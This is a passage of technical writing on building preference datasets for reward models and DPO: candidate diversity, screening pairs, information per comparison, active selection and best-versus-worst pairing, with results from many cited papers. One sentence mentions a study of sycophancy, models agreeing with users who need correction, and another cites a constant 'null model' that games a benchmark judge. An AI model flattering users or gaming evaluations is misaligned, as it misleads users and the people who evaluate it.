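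These scores overstate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. That leaves a real excess of two to three times. Repetition was also common in their own test of 15 newer models, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. Rewording the prompt made responses more varied by several measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

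### What models learned from each kind of pool

To find out whether similar candidates limit learning, Zhang and colleagues trained models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics. They kept its prompts (5,463 for training and 608 for testing) and varied only the source of the candidates:

- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models (not the same 21 as in the survey comparison)
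- negatively-correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge chose the candidate that expressed it most. The judge broke ties arbitrarily, so the label was random when all four candidates were alike.

The researchers then tried four ways of learning from the choices. The simplest put ten prompts with their chosen answers into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate chosen answers. DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both started from the SFT model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses and learns from how each scores relative to the group's average. The judge scored each of these responses against a candidate from the dataset.

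The table gives win rates in percent for the smaller of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A win means the judge found more of the target value in the trained model's answer than in the original model's, and a rate of 50 means no change.

| Target value | Source of candidates | Ten examples | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | One model | 49 | 50 | 49 | 51 |
| | 21 models | 51 | 56 | 56 | 58 |
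| | Negatively correlated | 53 | 70 | 81 | 83 |
| Secular-rational | One model | 50 | 51 | 53 | 52 |
| | 21 models | 50 | 50 | 53 | 50 |
| | Negatively correlated | 54 | 57 | 70 | 64 |
| Survival | One model | 40 | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| | 21 models | 49 | 61 | 62 | 65 |
| | Negatively correlated | 43 | 74 | 81 | 80 |
| Self-expression | One model | 61 | 57 | 68 | 57 |
| | 21 models | 55 | 52 | 63 | 54 |
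| | Negatively correlated | 77 | 77 | 96 | 88 |

Across both model sizes, negatively correlated candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was for survival values, where ten examples from 21 models did better. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the standard methods fail on independently sampled candidates is slightly too strong, because training on candidates from 21 models did move the smaller model towards survival values, and DPO on one model's samples reached 68% for self-expression. Still, asking one model for varied responses worked much better than collecting responses from 21 models.

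In the secular-rational rows, DPO barely increased secular-rational responses until the candidates became more varied, even though such responses were already common in ordinary samples. The judge needed both the desired kind of response and a different kind to compare it with.

Part of the GRPO gain may come from a weaker KL penalty, because Zhang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β separately for each run. Most of the smaller model's runs on independent samples used a β of 0.4, while its runs on negatively-correlated samples used 0.1. But for traditional values, both runs used 0.1, and the win rate was still 51% with independent samples and 83% with negatively-correlated ones. The smaller model's DPO runs all used the same β.

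The win rates are also weak evidence of whether people would like the new answers. The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results. This makes the comparison between candidate sources fair, but it rewards anything the judge treats as a value. Given negatively correlated examples, one model answered a question about organic food "from a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. Announcing a viewpoint like this may win comparisons without improving the answer.

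When Zhang and colleagues built their own dataset, Community Alignment, they told the model to avoid such openings. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators chose among four responses according to their own opinions. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the responses were negatively correlated and one was the model's default.

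### From missing values to missing failures

The answers missing from these pools were acceptable ones that some people would have preferred. If a model never offers a reply that draws on faith, users who want one are immediately worse off. Leaving a bad response out of the pool, however, harms nobody unless the trained model goes on to produce it. The experiments therefore don't show that adding bad responses to a pool would make a model safer.

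Preference labels teach a model little about a feature that all the candidates share, whether they all avoid a mistake or all make it. Suppose four explanations of leap years all say that every fourth year is a leap year, although 1900 was not. The annotator has to choose an answer with the mistake, so the label does not train the model to avoid it.

Adding models may not prevent such shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Free-form answers leave more room to differ, but several strong models added to the pool may still make the same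 mistakes.

Variety in values doesn't guarantee variety in other respects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user, as part of a study of sycophancy (agreeing when the user needs correction). Both responses received the same grade in 69.8% of pairs in Community Alignment, which used negatively-correlated sampling, compared with 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 39.6% in HH-RLHF, which did not. The datasets also differ in their prompts, so the sampling method may not explain the gap. Still, most of the Community Alignment pairs in that analysis gave annotators no clear choice between more and less agreement.

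The same limit applies to rarer failures. Zhang and colleagues told the model that generated the pre-written prompts to avoid physical health, politics, misinformation and several other sensitive subjects. Questions about drug doses would therefore enter the dataset mostly when annotators happened to ask them. Even then, four responses with diverse values might all give the same dose.

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *PopAlign* that relying on different models or temperatures to create contrast between responses leaves the trained model prone to harmful responses, and they propose more varied ways of constructing pairs. For drug doses, the developer would have to request answers that give different doses. That works for failures the developer already has in mind, but a general request for diverse values is unlikely to reveal other failures.

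## Screening candidates before annotators see them

Even if the candidate pool contains a failure, a screen may delete it before anyone compares it with a better response. Some screens are simple rules, like those against repetition and cut-off answers in the leap-year example. Others use a second model to score every response and keep only the pairs that seem worth annotating. Screens of this second kind rely on assumptions about what the reward model can already do, and these assumptions are explicit in one published pipeline.

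### GPT-4 as a screener at Kuaishou

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, describe a four-step pipeline developed with Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They first filter prompts, using an existing reward model to compare their own fine-tuned model's answer with GPT-4's and keeping a prompt only if GPT-4's answer is clearly better. This removes about 10% of prompts. Several models of different sizes then write responses to the rest.

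In the third step, GPT-4 scores each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using criteria that depend on the type of prompt. The pipeline drops pairs whose scores are equal or extremely far apart, such as 5 and 1, which removes nearly 60% of the pairs. Human annotators review the rest, and nearly half of what they label is also discarded as unsuitable for training, leaving about 20% of the original material.

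Hu and colleagues drop ties because two equally good responses give the reward model nothing to distinguish, and two answers to a factual question may even be identical. They drop extremes because they think "the [reward model] possesses the ability to distinguish samples with significant divergence". They do not say how many pairs of each kind they dropped.

The rule on extremes applies to pairs, so annotators can still see a very bad response next to a mediocre one. Suppose GPT-4 gives the full leap-year explanation a 5, the single correct sentence a 3 and the repetitive loop a 1. The explanation is never paired with the loop, but each can be paired with the single sentence. Differences in Bradley-Terry scores add, so if the explanation scores 2 points above the sentence and the sentence scores 2 above the loop, the explanation scores 4 above the loop, although nobody compared them. The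 premise is therefore reasonable when the pool contains middling responses to link the extremes, but weaker when a failure appears only beside excellent answers.

To test the pipeline, Hu and colleagues trained one reward model on about 54,000 pairs that had passed the GPT-4 screen and another on the roughly 30,000 left after human review. The table shows each model's average accuracy on four public preference benchmarks.

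| Size of reward model | After the GPT-4 screen | After human review as well |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 67.5% | 68.3% |
| 65 billion parameters | 70.4% | 71.4% |

Human review helped a little, even though it left far fewer training pairs. But both reward models learned from screened data, so the experiment did not test the effect of screening. Testing that would require training a third reward model on unscreened pairs and checking how all three score extreme responses, such as repetitive loops and insults. The separate check is needed because the benchmarks mostly compare ordinary responses.

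Hu and colleagues recommend their pipeline for the later stages of reward modelling, and suggest AI-labelled or public data for the early ones. That earlier data may have included the extremes, which makes the premise more plausible, but a developer who screens from the beginning cannot rely on earlier data to supply them.

### What screening saves

The most obvious reason to screen candidates is to save money on annotation. If the 54,000 pairs were 40% of what entered the third step, annotators would have had about 135,000 to review without screening. Expert labels cost even more. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) cite medical assistance as a case where each label may need specialist knowledge, and note that the difficulty of collecting labels at scale can also lower their quality.

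Dull material also tires annotators. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that when OpenAI collected step-by-step labels on solutions to mathematics problems, labellers in the first phase spent a lot of time on "long uninteresting solutions". Some solutions kept adding reasonable steps without making progress. The team changed the task so that it ended at the first mistake.

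Screening also spares human annotators from reading abuse, threats and descriptions of violence for hours at a time. This is a good reason to screen candidates, but it does not apply when the annotator is a model.

These are all reasons to save people's time or protect their wellbeing, and none requires the developer to leave the pair out of training. If everyone can see that a full explanation is better than a loop, the developer can record that preference without paying anyone to confirm it. To justify dropping the pair altogether, Hu and colleagues must also argue that it would teach the reward model almost nothing.

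### How much information a comparison carries

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain the idea with chess. A game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player, because everyone knows who will win.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that leads by g points wins with probability p = σ(g). The label is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p). This variance is also the Fisher information that the label carries about the gap g. Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number from data. If the total information is I, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√I.

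| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight of a single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

Going by p(1 − p) alone, one tie is worth about 14 pairs with a gap of 4. That supports dropping extremes, but it also makes ties the most valuable pairs of all, and the Kuaishou screen drops those as well. (GPT-4's ratings are on a different scale from Bradley-Terry scores, so a 5 against a 1 need not be a gap of 4 in the table.)

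The figure p(1 − p) is only half of the formula. For a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response, Shen and colleagues give the information in one pair as

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d is the list of differences between the two responses' features, and d dᵀ is the table of all products of those differences. Comparing pairs by p(1 − p) alone assumes that the responses in every pair differ equally in their features. The last column of the table drops that assumption. It supposes that the score is a weight times one feature, such as the number of correct facts, and that the true weight is 1. The gap then equals the difference in the feature, and the information about the weight is g² · p(1 − p). This is zero for a tie, greatest at a gap of about 2.4, and higher at a gap of 4 than at a gap of 1.

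When responses differ in several features, a pair with tied scores can be very informative. GPT-4 might give a 3 to both a fluent but false response and a true but clumsy one, and an annotator's choice between them would show how much the annotator values truth relative to fluency. A five-point scale produces many such ties, and a rule against equal scores removes them along with the pairs whose responses are truly identical.

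The formula also shows how much information a screen can remove. Suppose one feature records whether a response is a loop, its true weight is −4, and the other weights are known. A pair that differs only in this feature carries information of 0.018 about the weight. A hundred such pairs carry 1.8, which gives a standard error of about 0.75, enough to establish that loops are very bad. A million near-ties between responses without loops carry no information about this weight. Each extreme pair carries only a little, but if a screen removes every pair that contains a failure, the remaining pairs cannot replace the lost information. A neural network doesn't keep its features this separate, so training on other bad responses may also lower the score it gives a loop, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

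Another assumption is that p is correct. Nobody knows the true gap before annotation, so the developer has to use a model's estimate. If the reward model puts one response 4 points ahead and the annotator agrees, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.018. If the annotator disagrees, it has size 0.982, or 55 times as much. Pairs with a large estimated gap are uninformative only if the estimates are right, and a screen that removes these pairs also removes the labels that could reveal large errors in the estimates.

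Model scores and labels often disagree. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied a reward model to public preference datasets that had already been labelled. In four of them, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Either the label or the score could have been wrong, and many of the disagreements probably concerned close pairs, so the figures don't show how often the model is wrong when the score gap is extreme. Still, a single model's score is an unreliable basis for deleting data. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering on one signal was not enough. By combining several, they built a dataset that was 30% smaller than the best existing one and did better on key benchmarks, so heavy filtering can help ordinary performance.

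Finally, the formula counts labels without accounting for how long each one takes. An annotator may need far longer to choose between two good long answers than to reject gibberish, so a fair comparison would divide the information by the annotation time.

### Active selection

A developer can also use active learning, which means choosing pairs with the help of the reward model being trained, collecting labels, retraining the model and repeating the process. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main aim is to reduce the model's uncertainty quickly, though it can also matter whether the chosen examples are representative.

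*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two common rules that select opposite kinds of pairs. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs on which the reward model is least confident, while maximum-difference sampling picks those with the largest predicted gaps, on the assumption that their labels are more reliable. The Kuaishou screen tends to discard the pairs that each rule ranks highest.

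Shen and colleagues compared these rules with D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses the batch of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the batch carries no information about some feature or combination of features, so the method favors varied pairs as well as uncertain ones. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, responses from three open models, and a stronger reward model in place of human annotators. With D-optimal design, models learned to rank responses from fewer labels than with the alternatives, and the results were steadier.

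D-optimal design could in principle select a pair containing a rare failure, because the first example of a new feature adds a lot to the determinant. This can happen only if the pool contains the failure and the features distinguish it from other responses. Shen and colleagues started from ten ordinary responses per prompt. Their simulation also left out annotator fatigue and differences in how long pairs take to judge.

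Early in data collection, the pairs chosen so far may leave some combinations of features uncovered. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which selects both conversations and annotators, adds a small term to the information matrix to keep the calculation stable in this case. The term fades as labels accumulate, and it adds no information about the uncovered combinations. The paper also suggests watching the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which is near zero when a combination of features lacks data. A developer could use the same check to look for gaps left by a screen.

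Zhao and Jun argue that general-purpose designs such as D-optimality use labels on the wrong pairs when the goal is to learn which response is better in every pair. Suppose the estimated gap between the two responses is 5, give or take 3, in one pair and 0.2, give or take 1, in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is clear, so their method selects the second pair for labeling. It picks the pair whose margin of error exceeds the size of its estimated gap by the most.

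Their rule can require far fewer labels. In one of their theoretical examples, there are d separate comparisons, one a near-tie with a gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule that treats all uncertainty alike needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

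Policy training uses the size of a reward gap as well as its sign. At β = 0.5, if a looping response scores 2 points below a good answer, training multiplies its odds relative to that answer by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. If it scores 8 points below, the factor is e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. A method that stops collecting comparisons once the sign is clear may never gather enough data to tell these gaps apart. The guarantees also assume that some setting of the reward model's weights predicts the true preference probabilities for every pair. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's performance affects the policy trained with it.

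### Convincing wrong answers

OpenAI selected solutions for its mathematics dataset, PRM800K, by looking for the reward model's mistakes. The dataset contains about 800,000 labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions. Each label rates a step as positive, negative or neutral instead of comparing two responses, but the team still had to decide which solutions to show people. Lightman and colleagues thought that labels on obvious errors would be less valuable, so they chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly although the final answer was wrong.

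"Let's Verify Step by Step" collected most of its data in ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote many solutions per problem, the reward model ranked them, a program checked the final answers, and labellers received the highest-ranked wrong solutions. The reward model was retrained between rounds. In a small first phase without this selection, 85.1% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 13.2% once selection began. The share of correct steps still rose from 58.6% to 74.1%, because convincing wrong solutions contain many correct steps before the first mistake.

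This screen and Kuaishou's both remove obvious failures, but they treat the reward model's confidence differently. Hu and colleagues assume the model is right about extremes, while Lightman and colleagues look for cases where a separate check has shown it to be wrong. Such a check is possible in mathematics because a program can compare final answers, but it's much harder for a wedding toast or medical advice.

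Human labels were too expensive for a full-scale comparison of selected and unselected data, so the team ran a smaller comparison using their large reward model as the labeller. A small model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for training, 80% were the wrong ones it rated most convincing, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. This selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

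The result is better evidence for screening than Kuaishou's, because it includes an unscreened control. The test also left in any obvious errors, since the reward model had to pick the best of 500 solutions drawn at random, and training on the selected data still gave better results. However, the solutions came from a fixed model that the team never trained against the reward model, so the test covered only failures the model already made, not new ones that optimisation might produce.

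With 200 of the 1,000 solutions selected, however, performance fell slightly below the trend, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Retraining the selecting model between rounds was unstable in the small experiment and brought no gain. Data selected for one reward model may also be poorly suited to another. Lightman and colleagues avoided training their other reward model, which judges whole solutions by the final answer, on PRM800K alone because so many of that dataset's solutions were wrong.

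### Malformed answers and ties

Developers can also prevent a model from producing malformed answers. GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind, supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave quotations a fixed format and restricted decoding so that each quotation could contain only text copied from the source. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief fine-tuning.

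The raters' instructions stated that the evidence was always a genuine quotation, so the reward model had no labelled examples of invented ones. It also saw the quotation without the full document, so it could not have checked whether the quotation was genuine. This does no harm while responses are restricted to genuine quotations. If a developer later removed that restriction, the reward model could not be relied on to penalise a fabricated quotation that supported the answer well.

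Menick and colleagues kept the labels for other bad answers. Raters marked incoherent or off-topic answers as not plausible, and could declare a tie because both answers were bad. In training, a tie became a target of 50%. The reward model also learned to predict whether each answer was both plausible and supported, so it could still mark two tied answers as bad.

A recent legal dataset handles ties in the opposite way. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 100 criminal law questions, each with six sets of retrieved passages. Another model labelled every answer as attempted, abstained or unusable, then labelled the attempted answers for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. Of 3,600 comparisons, 2,380 were ties under these criteria. The team discarded the ties after labelling and kept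 the remaining 1,220 pairs.

None of the 1,220 pairs includes an "unusable" answer, meaning one that is incoherent, malformed or severely repetitive. The models wrote at temperature 0, so they may have produced few or none. In 957 of the pairs, one answer attempts the question and the other abstains. Abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and attempts about 94 or more, so the two were easy to tell apart by length. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 61.9% accuracy. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote the answers to balance their lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8% on test pairs rewritten in the same way. Two attempted answers with similar labels would have been closer in length, but many such pairs had been discarded as ties.

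### A selection effect

Screening can also change how good qualities appear to be related. Suppose coherence and helpfulness are independent across all candidate responses, each follows a standard normal distribution, and a screen keeps only responses where the two add up to more than 1. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, so the cutoff is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, and 24% of responses pass.

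Among responses that pass the screen, coherence and helpfulness have a correlation of about −0.62, because a response weak in one quality passes only if it is unusually strong in the other. The sum and difference of the two qualities are independent, and the screen cuts the variance of the sum from 2 to 0.47 but leaves the variance of the difference at 2. The covariance of the two qualities is then (0.47 − 2)/4 = −0.38 and the variance of each is (0.47 + 2)/4 = 0.62, so their correlation is −0.38/0.62, or about −0.62.

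This need not bias the reward model. Suppose annotators value coherence and helpfulness equally, so that the true score is their sum. If the reward model can measure both, it will recover the right weights from enough surviving pairs, because the screen selects responses by these qualities and doesn't change how annotators label a pair with given qualities. The developer needs somewhat more pairs to get the same precision as without the screen.

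Screening can distort the reward model when it can measure only coherence. Among responses that pass the screen, one that is a point more coherent is on average 0.62 points less helpful, so if annotators value the two qualities equally, its overall lead is only 0.38 points. The reward model will therefore give coherence much too little weight. If annotators value helpfulness twice as much as coherence, the average lead becomes 1 − 2 × 0.62, or about −0.2, and the reward model learns to prefer less coherent text. That preference is useful for judging responses that passed the screen, because the less coherent ones are more helpful. It fails for responses that would not have passed, which the trained policy may produce.

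Reward models read whole responses, so they can probably detect both coherence and helpfulness. They are more likely to miss factual errors. A large screening model may detect a wrong drug dose that a small reward model cannot. If the screening model passes some clumsy responses because they are accurate and some inaccurate ones because they are fluent, the reward model may learn to penalise fluency.

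Selecting pairs by their labels, by contrast, can distort even a reward model that measures everything. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. At a true gap of 1, the better response wins 73.1% of single votes but 95.3% of unanimous verdicts, which is the single-vote rate for a gap of 3. Requiring three matching votes cubes the odds, so every gap triples. The responses are still ranked correctly, but the fitted scores are three times too large, and training a policy on them with the same β has the same effect as using the correct scores with a third of that β.

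## Building pairs from the best and worst of n samples

When a model replaces human annotators, labels cost little, so a developer can score every candidate before choosing training pairs. Developers usually sample n responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model or an AI judge, and take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This max-min pairing leaves the other n − 2 responses out of training.

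Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used this method to train a family of open Japanese models. The model being trained wrote four responses per prompt, with the same temperature and top-p as in the leap-year example, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored them for helpfulness. For a separate set of safety prompts, the best response had to score above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and beat the worst by at least 1 point.

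The smaller model's training set contained 154,561 pairs, of which 1,193 (0.8%) came from the safety prompts. For the rest, the judge looked at qualities such as usefulness, correctness and depth, so an answer with a harmful detail could still win on helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by a factor of more than 1.5, because length can bias the data. This is a real risk. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two open models for three rounds on pairs built from GPT-4o's ratings, with no length limit. The average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral 7B. But a length rule also removes some failures from the data. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit may be ten times as long as a good explanation, and a bare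 refusal may be a tenth as long. If such a response scores lowest, the rule drops the pair, and the prompt contributes no pair unless another response tied for last place.

### More samples, lower win rates

With more than four samples, the best response gets better and the worst gets worse, which ought to make the contrast clearer. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they fine-tuned themselves and one instruction-tuned by the developer. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt at temperature 0.8, scored them with the public reward model ArmoRM, and trained each model with DPO on the resulting pairs.

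The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a response has a 97.7% chance of scoring above μ − 2σ. The chance that five responses all do so is 0.977⁵ = 89%, so the worst of five falls below μ − 2σ for the other 11% of prompts. The table lists these probabilities alongside the win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after max-min pairing, including a later run with 400 samples.

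| Samples per prompt | Expected score of the worst | Chance that the worst is below μ − 2σ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | μ − 1.16σ | 11% | 45.2% |
| 20 | μ − 1.87σ | 37% | 46.9% |
| 60 | μ − 2.32σ | 75% | 43.0% |
| 200 | μ − 2.75σ | 99% | 43.1% |
| 400 | μ − 2.97σ | over 99.9% | 42.0% |

The model scored 23.8% before DPO, so the recipe helped at every sample size, though less beyond 20 samples. Both Mistral models also declined eventually, and the other Llama model fluctuated without improving.

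### Twenty-one pairings

To find out which responses make good pairs, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven by score: the lowest, the highest, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven positions allow 21 pairings in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Testing every pairing on four models took 84 DPO runs.

Pairing a response at μ + 2σ with one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the best and worst of five samples. When the chosen response was the maximum, rejecting the response at μ − 2σ gave 48.12%, about 5 points more than rejecting the minimum of all 200 samples (43.11%). Pairs with similar scores did much worse, and μ + 2σ against μ + σ reached only 34.63%. Some of these pairs were probably also mislabeled, because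 the reward model's errors reverse the true order more often when the gap is this small.

A repeat with 400 samples gives the clearest view of the pattern. The figures are again length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Rejected response | Maximum as chosen | μ + 2σ as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
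| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

A wide range of rejected responses works nearly as well as the one at μ − 2σ, which Xiao and colleagues call crucial. With the maximum as the chosen response, rejecting an average response instead of the one at μ − 2σ lowered performance by less than a point. Performance fell much more when the rejected response was the minimum or was almost as good as the chosen one.

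Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, since a plain win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the response nearest to μ − 4σ, which gave 43.61%. Under a normal distribution, the worst of 200 responses scores that low in fewer than 1% of prompts, so the response nearest to μ − 4σ is nearly always the minimum. That run therefore used almost the same data as the one that rejected the minimum (43.11%), and their results differed by half a point. This suggests that the 5-point loss from rejecting the minimum is real.

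The 3-point gain over the best and worst of five is less certain. Xiao and colleagues also quote an earlier result of 48.2% for five-sample DPO on the same model, from the team whose setup they followed. Their best pairing at 200 samples only matched that result.

### Why the lowest loss did not give the best model

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six of the datasets, all of which used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The max-min pairs had the lowest loss, while the loss for pairs that rejected the response at μ + 2σ stopped falling early. They suspect that max-min training overfits to outliers. They suggest that the score gap between the extremes grows with n until the log-sigmoid of the gap saturates and gives little further signal.

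The score gap in that formula comes from the reward model and does not enter the DPO loss. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that DPO receives only the chosen and rejected responses, not the scores used to pair them. The policy and the reference policy are identical at the start of training, so every pair begins with a loss of 0.69, whatever its score gap.

Saturation can still set in during training if the policy quickly learns to tell the two responses apart. A loop is easy to tell from a good explanation, so a few updates may make loops much less likely and bring the loss near zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss is lowest when the rejected response has a probability near zero, regardless of the probability of the chosen one. A low training loss may therefore mean that the policy has learned little beyond avoiding obviously bad text. Xiao and colleagues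 did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. If it is right, the max-min pairs trained the policy to avoid extreme failures, which would hardly improve its score on a benchmark of ordinary questions.

### The worst of five as a shortcut

Sampling hundreds of responses to locate μ − 2σ takes a lot of compute, so Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all n as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution its expected score is μ − 1.16σ. The expected minimum would reach μ − 2σ with about 27 samples.

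With the shortcut, all four models still improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. The results for 400 samples suggest a reason, since rejecting near μ − σ was almost as good as rejecting at μ − 2σ. Only the chosen response changes as n grows in the shortcut, so the improvement must come from higher quality in the chosen responses. This agrees with the advice in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* to include enough high-reward responses and not to select only for clear preferences.

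An earlier recipe rejected responses that were even less extreme. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) built their high-quality dataset by choosing the best of 16 responses and rejecting one of the other 15 at random. If scores are normally distributed, the rejected response averages only 0.12σ below the mean.

### What happens to the extreme tail

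These rules differ greatly in how many failures they reject. Suppose a failure occurs once in a thousand responses and the reward model always scores it lowest. Max-min pairing over 200 samples would reject it in 18% of prompts, or about 10,900 out of 60,000. The worst-of-five rule would reject it in about 300. Rejecting at μ − 2σ would almost never select the failure, because about four or five of the 200 responses score below that point and the failure would be the lowest of them.

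Failures can also distort μ and σ. Suppose 195 of 200 responses are ordinary answers, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, and the other five are loops that score about −8. The loops pull the overall mean down to −0.2 and raise the standard deviation to 1.6, which puts μ − 2σ at −3.4. The nearest response is the worst ordinary answer, at about −2.7, so the rule never chooses a loop as the rejected response, even though loops make up 2.5% of the pool.

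Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether this makes the trained model more likely to loop. If a model fails once in a thousand answers, a single run through AlpacaEval's 805 questions has about a 45% chance of containing no failure, and one failure would barely change the win rate. Xiao and colleagues found no decline on four academic benchmarks, but those test knowledge, reasoning and common misconceptions. A high AlpacaEval score also doesn't guarantee useful answers. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "null model" that always returned the same specially crafted response reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A direct test would sample many thousands of responses from a model trained with max-min pairs and from one trained at μ − 2σ, and count the loops, gibberish and unsafe answers from each.

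Very poor rejected responses may not always lower the win rate. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Raising the minimum gap lowered the average rating of the rejected responses from 3.70 to 0.92 and left far fewer pairs, but the win rate changed by at most 2.4 points. However, their pipeline had already dropped candidates with certain degenerate character sequences, and their pools were small, so they had fewer extreme outliers than Xiao and colleagues.

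### When the scorer picks the pairs

In the pipelines with human annotators, a person could overrule the screening model's judgment of which response was better. In max-min pairing, the same score determines both which responses form the pair and which one is labeled as preferred. If the scorer gives a bad response the highest score, DPO trains the policy to produce it.

Drawing more samples per prompt makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the scorer overrates. Suppose 1% of the untrained policy's responses contain a fluent falsehood, and the scorer ranks these responses above every correct answer. Such a response would be chosen for 4% of prompts with four samples and 87% with 200. Taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean score (μ − 2σ) does not fix this, because it does not change which response is chosen. Taking the chosen response from μ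 + 2σ would help only if the overrated response scored well above that point.

Using one model to write, filter and judge answers makes its mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Before DPO, LLM-jp-4 was trained to imitate example answers, most of which gpt-oss-120b had written and then filtered for quality. gpt-oss-120b also judged the DPO candidates later. If it gets a leap-year rule wrong, it may write the error into an example answer, approve that answer, and then prefer candidates that repeat the error. Liu and colleagues did, however, use a different model, GPT-5.4, to judge the finished models' conversations.

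In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied one candidate per prompt, rated all the candidates and judged the final evaluation. The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose by 13.6 points, compared with 8.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead. GPT-4o may be the better rater, or the trained model may have scored higher because the same model rated its training data and judged its responses. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

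A scorer that is good at finding the best response may still build poor pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* compares two ways of combining a critic's component scores, a hard gate and a plain sum. With the same base model, candidate pool and number of pairs, the policy trained on gated pairs met the target in 31.1% of samples, compared with 13.4% for the policy trained on summed-score pairs.

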